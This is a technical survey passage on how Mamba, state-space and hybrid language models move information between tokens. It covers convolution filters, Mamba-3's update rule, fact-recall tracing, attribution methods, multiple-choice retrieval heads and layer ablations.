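The filter's weights depend on the current token's vector. In "the old can opener", "can" is a noun, but in "the old can swim" it is a verb. The last word shows which reading is right, so a filter computed from that word's vector can combine the preceding words differently in the two phrases.

Sieberling and colleagues designed a recall task with keys of one, two or three tokens, each followed by a special token that gives the key's length. If the prompt contains both "a b c" and "b c" as keys, a fixed filter can't include "a" for the first key and leave it out for the second. One-layer transformers with input-dependent filters did better on this task than those with fixed filters or none.

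The filters also improved language models. These are the perplexities of models with about 300 million parameters, trained on 15 billion tokens:

| Model | No convolution | Fixed filter | Input-dependent filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 19.12 | 18.66 | 18.01 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 18.93 | 18.75 | 17.95 |
| Mamba-2 | 20.26 | 19.30 | 18.72 |

Removing the fixed filter reduced Mamba-2's performance about five times as much as Gated DeltaNet's. This agrees with Boesch and Wee's results, in which the delta-rule model recovered most of its accuracy without a convolution after tuning, but Mamba-2 did not. Mamba-2's built-in convolution may already supply most of the local mixing the model needs, which would help explain both why removing it does so much harm and why Mamba-2 gained least from Canon layers in Allen-Zhu's runs.

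The improvement from input-dependent filters looks like evidence that transformers need better local mixing. But Sieberling and colleagues also tried filters of different widths, including a width of 1, which combines a token only with itself:

| Width of the input-dependent filter | Perplexity of the transformer |
|---|---|
| No filter | 19.12 |
| 1 | 18.42 |
| 2 | 18.17 |
| 3 | 18.08 |
| 4 | 18.10 |

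A filter of width 1 gives 0.70 of the 1.02 points gained with a width of 4, although it moves no information between positions. It only rescales each channel by an amount that depends on the token, much like a gate. It also beats the fixed filter of width 4, which scored 18.66. About two thirds of the benefit therefore does not depend on neighbouring tokens, and most of the rest comes from the token immediately before.

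Filters on the values alone gave the lowest perplexity, 18.56, compared with 18.69 on the queries and 18.83 on the keys. This order is surprising if the filter's purpose is recall, because induction needs the previous token's information in each key, so filters on the keys should help most. These filters had a width of 4, so they both rescaled each token and mixed in its neighbours. Repeating the comparison at a width of 1 would show how much of each gain comes from the neighbouring tokens.

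All of these models had convolutions from the start of training, but researchers can also add them when converting a pretrained transformer into a hybrid. Sieberling and colleagues note that one such project, Jet-Nemotron, applied input-dependent filters to the values. In *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026) found that a Jet-Nemotron model with 2 billion parameters retrieved a hidden sentence from a text of about 32,000 tokens 99.8% of the time, but never from one of 128,000. The conversion also replaced attention layers with recurrent ones and used 400 billion tokens of training, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the filters.

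### How Mamba-3 manages without one

Mamba-3 has no separate short convolution. Instead, Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, changed the state update so that it includes the previous token's input:

h_t = A_t h_(t-1) + (1 - λ_t) Δ_t A_t B_(t-1) x_(t-1) + λ_t Δ_t B_t x_t

Δ_t is the step size, shown separately from B_t in this formula. The layer computes λ_t, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. When λ_t is 1, the middle term disappears and the update is the same as in Mamba-2.

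The formula for updating the state comes from treating the text as samples of a continuous signal. The layer has to estimate how much input arrived between consecutive samples. Mamba-2 uses only the later sample, while Mamba-3 takes a weighted average of both. This average is a convolution of width 2 whose weights depend on the text.

Suppose every step size is 1 and A_t is 0.5. A token with λ = 0.6 enters the state with a weight of 0.6, and half of that, 0.3, remains at the next token. The middle term then adds between 0 and 0.5, depending on the next token's λ. The total is 0.3 if that λ is 1 and 0.8 if it is 0. The next token can therefore change the previous token's weight in the state.

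An ordinary convolution mixes tokens before the layer multiplies address and content, so for the pair "C 3", the layer can store 3 under C's address. As Lahoti and colleagues point out, Mamba-3's convolution instead acts on B_t x_t, after the multiplication. It adds C stored under C's address to 3 stored under 3's address, and neither term lets a later C retrieve 3. Based on the equations, this part of the update can't replace an ordinary convolution for joining a key to its value within one layer.

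Mamba-3 also adds learned constants to B_t and C_t. Lahoti and colleagues suspect that these make part of the layer behave like a convolution. The constants match each other regardless of the tokens, so recent tokens can reach the output without a match specific to them. Recall could then take two layers, as it did in the Mamba models that learned Associative Treecall without convolutions.

Lahoti and colleagues tested these changes in models with 440 million parameters:

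| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Mamba-3 without the constants or the new update | 16.68 |
| Mamba-3 without the constants | 16.49 |
| Mamba-3 | 15.72 |
| Mamba-3 with a short convolution added | 15.85 |

Adding a convolution to the full model made it slightly worse, so Mamba-3 evidently doesn't need one to predict text well. The new update alone lowered perplexity by only 0.19, and adding the constants lowered it by another 0.77. The table has no model with the constants and the old update, so we can't tell how much the new update contributes once the constants are present. It also has no model with a convolution in place of both changes, which would be the most direct test of whether the changes replace the convolution.

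Mamba-3 does about as well as Mamba-2 at retrieving information from real documents. With 1.5 billion parameters, it scored 40.1% on SQuAD, a test of answering questions from a passage, compared with 39.1% for Mamba-2. On SWDE, which tests extraction from semi-structured data, it scored 28.5% and Mamba-2 scored 30.7%. A transformer of the same size scored 46.6% on SQuAD and 48.9% on SWDE.

The two models may bring the answer to the final position in different ways despite their similar scores. Arora and colleagues' restoration test, run on a two-layer Mamba-3 trained on recall, could show whether they do. Recovery at the value would point to induction across two layers, while recovery only at the final position would mean that the first layer alone brings the answer there, as in most of the Mamba models.

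## Recalling facts in Mamba: from the subject to the final token

In the recall tasks so far, the answer was in the prompt. To complete "Beats Music is owned by", a model has to get the answer, "Apple", from its weights. The final token, "by", doesn't identify the company, so information about the subject, "Beats Music", still has to reach the final position. The model could look up the owner at the subject's tokens and move the answer to the final position, or move the subject's identity there and look up the owner at that point. It also needs the relation, "is owned by", because a question about the company's location would have a different answer.

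### Restoring the subject layer by layer

Sharma and colleagues traced how Mamba-2.8b, which has 64 layers, recalls facts. One prompt was "Michael Jordan professionally played", with the answer "basketball". The corrupted prompt replaced the subject with one that has a different answer, such as Pelé, who played soccer. In the corrupted run, they restored the residual-stream vector from the clean run at one position and layer. They then measured recovery, the share of the correct answer's lost probability that this restored.

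On average over 400 facts, restoring the vector at the subject's last token had a strong effect in the early and middle layers. Around layer 46 this effect disappeared, and recovery at the final position jumped to 1. High recovery at the final position was inevitable in the last layers, but the abrupt change is informative. If information had moved gradually through the second half of the model, the effect at the subject would have faded over many layers while recovery at the final position grew. The switch was sharper than in Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size.

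Restoring the SSM outputs alone, in windows of ten layers, had a strong effect only at the final position in late layers. Attention outputs in GPT models show the same pattern, which suggests that Mamba's recurrent layers serve the same function as attention.

Sharma and colleagues also edited facts by making a small change to one weight matrix, for example so that the model would name England as the country Emmanuel Macron leads. The method calculates the change from the vector at the subject's last token. Edits to a layer's output projection worked well in a range of early and middle layers, but after about layer 43 they carried over less well to rewordings of the prompt. This fits the restoration result, because a late change at the subject is unlikely to reach the final position.

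### Blocking everything a token passes on

The restoration experiment shows where the information is, but not which tokens supply it in each layer. To find out, Sharma and colleagues used their blocking method, which replaces a token's vector with an average just before the convolution. They applied it to 700 facts, in ten neighbouring layers at a time.

Blocking all the subject's tokens lowered the right answer's probability in two ranges of layers. The first was the early layers. "Jordan" could be a country or one of many people, so the model has to combine it with "Michael" before it can recognise the subject. The second was layers 43 to 48, where the restoration experiment had found the switch. Here the model is probably passing information about the recognised subject to later tokens.

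When Sharma and colleagues blocked only the subject's last token, later layers could compensate for blocking in the very early layers. The probability instead fell around layers 20 and 21, which they suggest is when the model needs the complete subject to retrieve facts about it. After layer 30, blocking the last token had an effect similar to that of blocking the whole subject, but weaker. The last token may not hold all the relevant information. In "Eiffel Tower", for example, the tokens of "Eiffel" are more informative than "Tower".

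Blocking the tokens outside the subject, which specify the relation, lowered the probability by up to 50% in the early-middle layers.

The block affects every later position, so the second dip doesn't establish that the final position receives information directly from the subject. Suppose that layer 44 carries information about "Beats Music" to "owned", and layer 46 carries the result from "owned" to "by". Blocking the subject in layer 44 would then lower the probability of "Apple", just as it would if "by" received information directly from the subject.

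The block also changes the layer's output at the blocked token, because the convolution and the SSM both include the current token. The dip at layers 20 and 21 could therefore come from disrupted processing at the subject rather than from information failing to reach other positions.

### Cutting the link between two positions

Endy and colleagues made a narrower cut. They zeroed the implicit attention weight from chosen tokens to the final token, so the subject could influence "is" and "owned" as usual. They used 672 facts that all their main models completed correctly, and cut the links in nine consecutive layers at a time. The largest models they compared were Mamba-1 (2.8 billion parameters), Mamba-2 (2.7 billion), Falcon-Mamba (7 billion) and GPT-2 (1.5 billion).

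| Source of the link to the final token | Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba | Mamba-2 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Drop in late-middle layers | Drop in late-middle layers | Drop in late-middle layers |
| Relation | Drop in later layers, then a sharp rise | Drop in later layers | Large drop in the earliest layers, smaller later |
| First token | Little effect | Little effect | Clear drop |
| Final token itself | Drop in later layers, then a rise to nearly 1 | No strong dependence | Little effect |

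All four models needed the link from the subject to the final token in the late-middle layers. In the Mamba models, the sensitive layers were at roughly 70% of the depth, or around layer 45 of 64. This is close to Sharma and colleagues' second dip and helps explain it, because the final position reads at least some of the subject's information from the state without another token relaying it.

A plausible cause of the first-token result is that a transformer's attention weights, unlike Mamba's, must sum to 1. Even when a position needs no information from earlier tokens, its attention must go somewhere, and it often goes to the first token. Endy and colleagues also found the first-token effect in nearly all the Llama 3 and Mistral transformers they tested.

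But Mamba treats the first token differently from most others. Jiang and Zhang found that its step sizes are unusually large at start-of-text markers and line breaks, so these tokens write strongly into the state. Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 models found a hidden item in 1,024 tokens of text in all 30 trials, but failed in all 30 after the researchers disabled the units that responded most to the start marker. Those units may have other functions, so the failures can't be attributed to the first token alone. A first token can also affect the prediction by changing how the model processes later tokens, and cutting its direct link to the final token doesn't remove that influence.

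### Why would cutting a link help?

In Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba, cutting the final token's link to itself in the last nine layers raised the correct answer's probability to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. By cutting the link in one layer at a time, Endy and colleagues traced this rise in Mamba-1 to the last layer alone. They called the result surprising and did not explain it.

Perhaps the last layer normally makes the model's predictions less certain. Suppose the three most likely tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, and all other tokens have negligible probability. The three probabilities are then 67%, 24% and 9%. If removing part of the last layer made the logits five times as large, the first token's probability would rise to over 99% without any added information about the fact. The right answer would become more likely because Endy and colleagues chose facts for which it was already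 the most likely token.

The check on a broader set of facts can't test this explanation because it also used only prompts that the model had completed correctly. Making the same cut on prompts that the model gets wrong would be a better test. If the probability of the model's top wrong answer also rose to nearly 1, the last layer would be controlling the model's confidence rather than its knowledge of the fact.

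### Routes that the knockout leaves open

Setting these weights to zero changes only the SSM. Endy and colleagues list the convolution among the operations that don't involve other tokens, but in Mamba it combines up to four positions. The table shows what this means for "Beats Music is owned by", assuming each word is one token and the knockout cuts the links from both subject tokens to "by".

| Position | Tokens in the convolved input | SSM link to "by" |
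|---|---|---|
| Beats | Beats | Cut |
| Music | Beats, Music | Cut |
| is | Beats, Music, is | Open |
| owned | Beats, Music, is, owned | Open |
| by | Music, is, owned, by | Open |

Both subject tokens can still reach the final position within the same layer. The convolution at "by" includes "Music", and the inputs at "is" and "owned" include both words. Sharma and colleagues had tried subtracting only the contribution from one position's convolved input, but Mamba-2.8b could often still use the blocked token in copying and fact-recall prompts.

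The drop that Endy and colleagues found is still good evidence that the model uses the links they cut, but it probably understates how much the final position depends on the subject. A weak effect is harder to interpret, because the information may have reached the final position by a route they did not cut.

The convolution could also explain part of the difference between Mamba and GPT-2 on relation tokens. Other researchers found a shifted write in smaller Mamba models, where the subject's last token enters the state at the next position. If this model does the same, that position in this prompt is "is", which counts as part of the relation, so cutting the relation's links would also remove information about the subject. The late-layer drop in Mamba would then come partly from losing that information. One could test this by cutting the link from the first token after the subject separately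 from the links of the other relation tokens.

Because each window covers nine layers, the result also may not show whether one layer matters or several. If only layer 45 mattered, all nine windows that include it, from 37–45 to 45–53, would show a drop. Several layers that each contribute a little could produce much the same curve. Nine layers are also 37.5% of the smallest Mamba-1 model, which has 24 layers, and cutting that many did much more harm there than in larger models.

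Endy and colleagues repeated the test with windows of 1 to 15 layers. The sensitive region for the subject stayed in the late-middle layers, but smaller windows gave less smooth curves, with short spikes at particular layers, so some layers matter more than others. Because smaller windows also had smaller effects, the subject's information probably reaches the final position through several layers. In the names task, by contrast, corrupting layer 39 of mamba-370m alone had a large effect. The comparison isn't exact, because a one-layer knockout leaves that layer's convolution open, while the patch at layer 39 corrupted the layer's whole input.

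### Channels that keep information and channels that lose it

To find out which parts of the state carry the subject, Endy and colleagues ranked each layer's channels by exp(a), the decay factor exp(Δ_t a) at a step size of 1. They then compared the slowest-decaying third with the fastest-decaying third.

Knocking out the links from the subject to the final token in only the slow channels had almost the same effect as knocking them out in all channels. Doing so in only the fast channels had little or no effect. This held for Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba. The slow and fast channels didn't differ in this way for links from relation tokens, the first token or the final token itself.

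Part of this result follows from the equations. If the step size is 1 at each of five tokens, a channel with a = -0.1 keeps 61% of a signal, while one with a = -1 keeps 0.7%, so removing the second channel's link changes almost nothing. But the ranking leaves out the step size. With steps of 0.01, the channel with a = -1 keeps 95% over the same five tokens, so a channel ranked as fast can still carry information across many tokens when the step sizes are small.

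Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, accounted for the step size by multiplying the actual decay factors over the whole context. They counted a channel as long-memory if more than 70% of its state entries kept at least 70% of their contents. In Falcon-Mamba, these channels were especially common in layer 17.

Airlangga and colleagues used prompts that listed sentences such as "Mike likes Sara. Olivier likes Alice." and then asked the model to complete one of them, so the answer came from the prompt rather than the weights. In the three layers with the most long-memory channels, they set the decay factors of those channels to zero at the first sentence. Recall of that sentence fell sharply, while the same change to an equal number of random channels did little harm. In the update equation, a decay factor of zero erases the old state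 but still adds the current token, so the change may have removed only part of the sentence.

The random channels help control for general damage, but many of them would have lost the first sentence by the end anyway. The experiment therefore suggests that slow channels help carry information from early tokens, but it doesn't show that the model also relies on layer 17 for stored facts.

### Reading a fact from the state

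If slow channels carry a fact past the tokens in between, the fact should be detectable in the state even when those tokens' own vectors don't contain it. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, looked for this in Mamba-2 with an unfinished sentence about the country north of the US state that has the Space Needle. The model correctly answered "Canada".

The analysis used a Jacobian lens, which ranks the words that a vector or state would make the model more likely to produce. The lens for each layer's state was calculated from how small changes in that state affect the final layer's vectors, averaged over 1,000 passages of text. The residual stream had a similar lens.

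In the state at layer 28, "Seattle" ranked first from the end of "Needle" to the final token. In the residual stream, it fell out of the top 100 in every layer examined at the tokens "its northern border", then returned to first place at the final position in a later layer. One would expect this if the state carries the city past the intervening tokens and a later layer reads it out.

Another example didn't follow this pattern. For a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" never entered the state's top 100 and appeared in the residual stream only near the end of the prompt. The model still gave the correct month number, 5. It may have kept the gemstone in its state and looked up the month late, or the lens may have missed "May" in the state.

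Like a probe, a lens can find information that the model doesn't use. It could find "Seattle" only because the model associates the city with the Space Needle, while the model uses "Washington" to reach "Canada". Wang and Reid also tried to change answers by editing such intermediate concepts. When they swapped two concepts in both the residual stream and the state of Mamba-2, the model gave the answer that matched the new concept in only 7 of 90 trials. A stronger edit made the model output the new concept itself much more often, frequently in place of the answer. The swap may have failed because it used the wrong direction, so this is only weak evidence that the concepts in the state don't matter.

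### Assigning the output to earlier tokens

Knockout requires a separate run for every link and window. Attribution methods instead divide an output among the tokens that contributed to it. Pitorro and Treviso's method, LaTIM, does this within each Mamba layer and includes the convolution. It adds up the paths between two tokens, then applies the gate and output projection to get an approximate contribution vector for each pair of positions.

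One way to turn this vector into a score is to take its length. Suppose three tokens contribute (4, 0), (-2, 0) and (1, 1) to an output of (3, 1). Their lengths are 4, 2 and 1.4, so the second token scores higher than the third, even though its contribution points away from the output. A second method, ALTI, measures how much closer to zero the output gets when a token's contribution is subtracted. The distance from zero is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, here 4. Subtracting either the first or the third contribution reduces it to 2, while subtracting the second increases it to 6. ALTI gives the first and third tokens half the credit each and the second none. A third method measures each contribution's effect on the predicted token's logit and combines the layers.

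Pitorro and Treviso tested whether LaTIM found the tokens a model should use. In small models trained to copy a 50-token string, each copied token should depend on the same token in the original or one of its neighbours. For Mamba-2, LaTIM's length-based version scored 0.86 out of 1 for ranking these positions above the others, compared with 0.49 for hidden attention, which leaves out the convolution. For Mamba-1, LaTIM's best version scored 0.47 and hidden attention scored 0.36.

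Pitorro and Treviso also compared the scores with word alignments in translation. On a German-to-English set with reference alignments, the error rate for the smallest Mamba-1 was 0.46 with LaTIM and 0.84 with hidden attention, each at its best layer. These tests support including the convolution only if the model uses the positions a person would expect. They didn't test LaTIM on stored facts or check its scores by cutting the highest-scoring links.

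*DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) runs the model on the original prompt and again with chosen tokens replaced by an end-of-text token, while keeping the response fixed. It then divides the change in the response's log-probability among the replaced tokens. Positive scores mark tokens that made the response more likely, and negative scores mark tokens that made it less likely.

DeltaTrace works backwards through the model, replacing ordinary gradients with slopes between the masked and original runs. When two quantities are multiplied and both change, it splits their joint effect equally. Suppose an attention weight rises from 0.2 in the masked run to 0.4 in the original, and the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 4. The product then rises from 0.2 to 1.6. DeltaTrace assigns 0.5 of this change to the weight (its change of 0.2 times the average value of 2.5) and 0.9 to the value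 (its change of 3 times the average weight of 0.3). Together these equal the total change of 1.4. Other ways of splitting the joint effect could also add up exactly, so the individual scores depend partly on this choice.

DeltaTrace handles convolutions without approximation because they are linear, and its slopes also handle SiLU exactly. Liang and colleagues derived the rules for attention and Gated DeltaNet, and tested the method on the transformer Qwen3-8B and the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B, but not on Mamba.

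One test masked the highest-scoring tokens first and measured how quickly the response became less likely. On the hybrid model, DeltaTrace outperformed an earlier method, FlashTrace, on 9 of 13 tasks. This test somewhat favours DeltaTrace, which masks tokens in the same way. Another test used questions that required several facts from a passage. DeltaTrace ranked all the supporting sentences within the top 30% of the text for 95.8% of the questions, compared with 58.3% for FlashTrace.

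The published scores give one total per input token and don't identify the layers that carried the token's information. But DeltaTrace also calculates slopes for the vectors inside the model, and the contributions should add up to the same sum at any depth. If DeltaTrace had rules for Mamba's state update, researchers could use it to compare the contributions at "Beats Music" and "by" after every layer, and see where the contribution at "Beats Music" falls and the one at "by" rises.

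## Answering multiple-choice questions through a few channels

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model needs a fact from its weights, but it also has to retrieve the letter of the right option from the prompt. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) studied this retrieval in pretrained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*. They used MMLU, which has prompts such as "___ is the central node of 802.11 wireless operations", followed by four options on separate lines ("A. WPA", "B. Access Point", "C. WAP" and "D. Access Port") and then "Answer:". The model should continue with "B".

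Bick and colleagues propose that models answer multiple-choice questions in two steps, which they call gather-and-aggregate. First, a component in one layer gathers each option into its last token, the newline. For example, the newline after "B. Access Point" holds a summary of the letter and the text. Next, a component in a later layer brings these summaries to the final position, giving the most weight to the right option's summary. These components are heads in transformers and Mamba-2, and single channels in Mamba-1. The proposal describes how the letter reaches the final position, but not how the model works out which option is right.

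### Removing layers, then heads

The experiments compared Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, with two SSMs. Falcon-Mamba-7B is a Mamba-1 model. Llamba-8B is a Mamba-2 model that its developers distilled from Llama by training it to imitate Llama's outputs.

Bick and colleagues first removed layers one at a time, starting from the end. Accuracy on MMLU hardly changed until they removed one particular layer, and then it collapsed. In Llama this was layer 17, counting from zero, so the first 18 of its 32 layers were enough to produce the right letter. On six other tests, which score whole answers instead of letters, accuracy declined steadily.

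They then removed the layers of the shortest version that still worked one at a time, restoring each before removing the next. The last two layers were critical for MMLU (16 and 17 in Llama and Llamba, and 35 and 36 of Falcon-Mamba's 64). Finally, they zeroed individual heads in these two layers to find the critical ones, and removed the rest. The table gives MMLU accuracy with only the critical heads left in these layers, and after removing the heads for one or both steps.

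| Pruned model | Both steps kept | Without gathering | Without aggregating | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3% | 24.4% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Llamba-8B | 58.9% | 42.2% | 38.0% | 29.8% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 52.3% | 35.9% | 39.4% | 25.0% |

In pruned Llama, one head performs each step, and removing either head lowers accuracy from 66% to about 25%, the rate expected from guessing. In Falcon-Mamba, a few channels are enough for 52% accuracy. Bick and colleagues describe these as four channels, but their results list four in each of the two layers, or eight in total. Each layer has 8,192 channels.

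The SSMs depend less strictly on the two steps and still score between 36% and 42% with one step missing. Perhaps earlier layers have already moved some of each option's content to its newline, which would let the second step work partly without the first. The gathering channels may also carry some of this content past the newline to the final position, which would let the first step work partly without the second.

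Bick and colleagues found that removing the critical heads barely changed the scores on the other six tests, and concluded that these heads serve retrieval specifically. The pruned models are weak evidence for this, because their average on those tests had already fallen to about 39%. Guessing would give about 33%, so the average had little room to fall further.

### Restricting what the heads can do

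Removing a head shows only that it matters, so Bick and colleagues tested what the remaining heads do by masking their attention weights, using implicit attention weights for the SSMs. The masks let the gathering heads move information only within an option and to its newline, and let the aggregating heads read only from the newlines. Accuracy stayed the same in all three models, so these heads don't need to do anything else for the model to choose the letter.

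The mask applied only to the last two layers. All the earlier layers could still mix tokens, so a newline may have held information about its option or the question before the gathering step. In Falcon-Mamba, a mask on the SSM's weights would also let information through the short convolution, as Endy and colleagues' knockout did. The convolution at a newline reaches three tokens back, which covers much of a short option such as "C. WAP".

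Masking also doesn't show what each summary contains. Resample ablation could test this by replacing the vector at the second newline, between the two critical layers, with the vector from a prompt that labels the same option "D". If the final position copies the letter from that newline, the answer should change from B to D.

### How concentrated retrieval is in the full models

A pruned model has no later layers to make up for a missing head, so testing one may overstate how much a single head matters. Bick and colleagues also tested the full Llama model by giving it a list of word-number pairs, such as "scallops:84", and asking for the number paired with one of the words. With 20 pairs, the model scored 85.6%, which fell to 76% without the gathering head and to 62% without the aggregating head. Both heads help, but the full model can often find the number when one of them is removed.

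The end of the prompt also affected how concentrated retrieval was. Removing single heads had clear effects with only 20 to 30 pairs when the prompt ended in "is", but similar effects appeared only with much longer lists when a space followed "is". Bick and colleagues suspect that the extra space spreads retrieval over more heads. A small change at the final position can therefore make a model look more or less dependent on a few components.

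They next ranked all the heads in several full models by how much removing each one lowered accuracy on these lists. They then removed the top 10, 20 or 30 and measured MMLU accuracy:

| Heads removed | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llamba-3B | Llamba-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.3% | 68.1% | 52.5% | 60.7% |
| 10 | 53.1% | 61.9% | 42.6% | 59.6% |
| 20 | 32.2% | 38.1% | 41.3% | 59.0% |
| 30 | 29.9% | 38.7% | 41.2% | 58.1% |

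In Llama-3.1-8B, removing 30 heads lowered the average on the six other tests by only 4 points, from 68.5% to 64.4%. This is better evidence of a specific effect than the results from the pruned models, because these scores had much further to fall. However, the published ranking of the 50 most important heads in Llama-3.1-8B includes neither of the two heads from the pruned model, even though removing them had clear effects on the same kind of list. The experiments on pruned and full models may therefore involve different heads.

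Bick and colleagues attribute Llamba-8B's slow decline to redundancy, with many weak heads each contributing to the task. Llamba-3B fits this explanation less well, since it lost 10 points when the first 10 heads were removed, more than either Llama model did.

The effect of removing heads also depends on the question format. Removing 20 heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on the science test ARC-Challenge by about 8 points in the usual format, but by 35 points when the same questions were presented as a conversation. The two formats use different scoring rules, so the drops are only roughly comparable.

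### Why SSM heads are less sharp

An attention head can give nearly all its weight to one newline. In Bick and colleagues' plots, the SSMs' aggregating heads also give weight to the tokens around the right newlines, and their gathering heads pick up tokens from outside the option. This adds irrelevant information to the summaries and to what reaches the final position.

Bick and colleagues attribute the blur to the recurrent state. Suppose an option has five tokens, starting with its letter and ending with a newline, and the state keeps 80% of its contents at each token. At the newline, 41% of the letter's signal remains, but so does 33% of the previous newline's. Slower decay preserves more of the letter but also more of the previous option.

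A Mamba layer can avoid this by taking a large step at the start of each option. If the decay factor at the letter is 0.05, only 2% of the previous option's signal is left at the newline, while the letter's own signal is unaffected. The equations therefore allow a fairly sharp boundary between options, so the trained models' blurred patterns could come from training as well as from the design.

The number of aggregating heads differs in the same direction. Pruned Llama needs one to reach 98% of its score, Llamba needs two to reach 95%, and Falcon-Mamba needs four channels to reach 86%. But one of Llama's heads outputs 128 numbers at each position, whereas each of Falcon-Mamba's Mamba-1 channels outputs one. Falcon-Mamba therefore needs more units but passes far fewer numbers. These may be enough because choosing among four letters takes only two bits.

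Other kinds of recall may involve many more channels. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) ranked SSM channels by the size of their activations multiplied by the gradients, then removed the top-ranked ones. This harmed copying clearly more than removing random channels only when 5% to 10% of the channels were removed. That is about a hundred times the share that Bick and colleagues kept in Falcon-Mamba's two critical layers.

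### Why small models seemed to work differently

Bick and colleagues found the same two steps in transformers and SSMs. However, Arora and colleagues found that small Mamba models usually moved the answer to the final position in a single layer. Bick and colleagues attribute the difference to the models and tasks, since Arora's models had at most three layers and were trained only on artificial recall.

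A more specific reason may be the distance between the tokens. In the artificial task, each value came right after its key, so a single layer could join them with its convolution and then carry them to the final position in its recurrent state. An option such as "B. Access Point" is often longer than the convolution's window, so a layer has to gather it with its recurrent state instead. The layer can't feed the result back into the same state at that token, so a later layer has to carry it to the final position. Small Mamba models without a convolution also used two layers when the distance between keys and values varied.

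On this view, both kinds of model first join related tokens and then look up the result. They differ in whether this takes one layer or two. Bick and colleagues didn't test this explanation by varying the length of the options. If it is right, answering questions with one-token options should depend less on a separate gathering layer.

### Attention as the last step in hybrids

If aggregating is the difficult step for an SSM, a hybrid model might use its attention layers for it. Bick and colleagues tested this in Zamba2-7B, which has about six Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer. They chose nine attention heads that were important for MMLU and zeroed only the attention weights from the final position to other tokens. The heads could still move information between earlier positions, and the Mamba-2 layers were unchanged.

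After the change, MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while the average on the other six tests stayed at about 70%. This is the study's most direct evidence about how information reaches the final position, because the change left the rest of the model running. With only the remaining routes, including all the Mamba-2 layers, the model scored about 10 points above guessing on MMLU, compared with 39 points when intact.

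Bick and colleagues also added attention to an SSM. They trained each layer of a Llamba model separately to imitate the matching layer of Llama, without training the whole model together. The resulting model scored 64% on the other six tests, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, compared with Llama's 67%. They then replaced one layer at a time with the original Llama layer. Most replacements made little difference or lowered MMLU accuracy, but replacing layer 17 raised it to 50%. Replacing only one head in that layer raised it to 44%, and replacing two raised it to 50%.

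This locates much of the problem in layer 17, but it doesn't show that an SSM layer can't do the job. The ordinary Llamba-8B, whose layers were trained together, scored about 60% on MMLU without any attention. Training each layer separately may have kept layer 17 from learning the necessary skill.

A later experiment by Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, supports this. They started from Llama-3.2-1B, which has 512 attention heads. They kept the heads that mattered most for retrieving values from a list, replaced the rest with recurrent heads, and trained the whole model to imitate the original.

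| Attention heads kept | Values from a list | SWDE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 27.7% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 90.0% | 66.0% | 40.3% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 71.1% | 42.1% |
| 20 | 99.3% | 72.5% | 43.0% |
| All (original model) | 99.3% | 78.6% | 46.0% |

Ten attention heads restored nearly all the accuracy on lists and most of it on SWDE, an extraction test. But the version with no attention scored 39.2% on MMLU, only 7 points below the original. After joint training, recurrent heads can evidently bring one of four answer letters to the final position fairly well, but they have much more trouble with one value from a long list, where the state has to keep many entries distinct.

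The recurrent heads still contributed in the hybrid with 20 attention heads. Removing a single head lowered accuracy on lists below 70% for 11 of the attention heads and 5 of the 492 recurrent heads. Cutting the state from 64 entries to 8 lowered accuracy on lists from 99.3% to 90.0%, and cutting it to 4 lowered accuracy to 72.6%.

### What other ablations of hybrids add

Michalak and Abreu, whose earlier result was that hybrids retrieve nothing without attention, also measured the hybrid Jamba's accuracy on MMLU. It fell by about 42 points when they removed attention, but by only 6 when they kept 5 of the 32 heads in each attention layer. Both changes lowered scores on GLUE, a set of simpler language tests, by less than 10 points, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the 42-point drop.

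They also restricted attention at different stages in another hybrid, RecurrentGemma-2B. With attention turned off while it read the prompt, the model scored 69% at finding a hidden sentence, compared with 50% normally. When its attention couldn't reach the hidden sentence while it wrote the answer, the score fell to 4%. The recurrent layers could therefore prepare the sentence for retrieval, but the model needed attention to retrieve it. Because the answer has several tokens, the model could do this at positions after the end of the prompt.

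Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, show how easily such tests can mislead. In two small hybrids, removing all the attention or all the recurrent components lowered MMLU accuracy to between 21% and 25%:

| Model | Intact | Without recurrent components | Without attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 48.9% | 25.0% | 21.4% |
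| Falcon-H1-0.5B | 56.8% | 22.4% | 22.8% |

The last column is only weak evidence that attention is essential for bringing the letter to the final position. Qwen3.5-0.8B averaged 21.0% over five tests without its six attention layers, but it scored almost the same, 20.6%, when six random layers were removed instead. We can therefore learn little about what the missing parts do from a fall to the guessing rate after such a large removal. The test on Zamba2 is more informative because it changed only nine heads, and only at the final position.

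The two kinds of component differed more clearly in their effect on perplexity. Falcon-H1-0.5B's perplexity rose from 5.6 to 17.7 without attention and to 295 without the SSMs. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) similarly reports that attention matters more for questions that require retrieval, while recurrent layers matter more for predicting text.

Recurrent layers may help attention find the right place even when attention carries the answer. *Who Asks, Who Answers* found that in larger Qwen3.5 models this guidance comes from a chain of linear-attention blocks, each of which helps a later attention layer form its query. A single attention layer may therefore look like the bottleneck even though its query depends on many recurrent layers.

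### Layer 20 and another meaning of "bottleneck"

Sunku Mohan and colleagues mainly analyse layer 20 of mamba-130m. They use "bottleneck" for a layer where the entropy of parameter contributions peaks. If four pieces of a layer's parameters contribute equally, the entropy is 1.39. If one contributes 97% and the others 1% each, it is 0.17.

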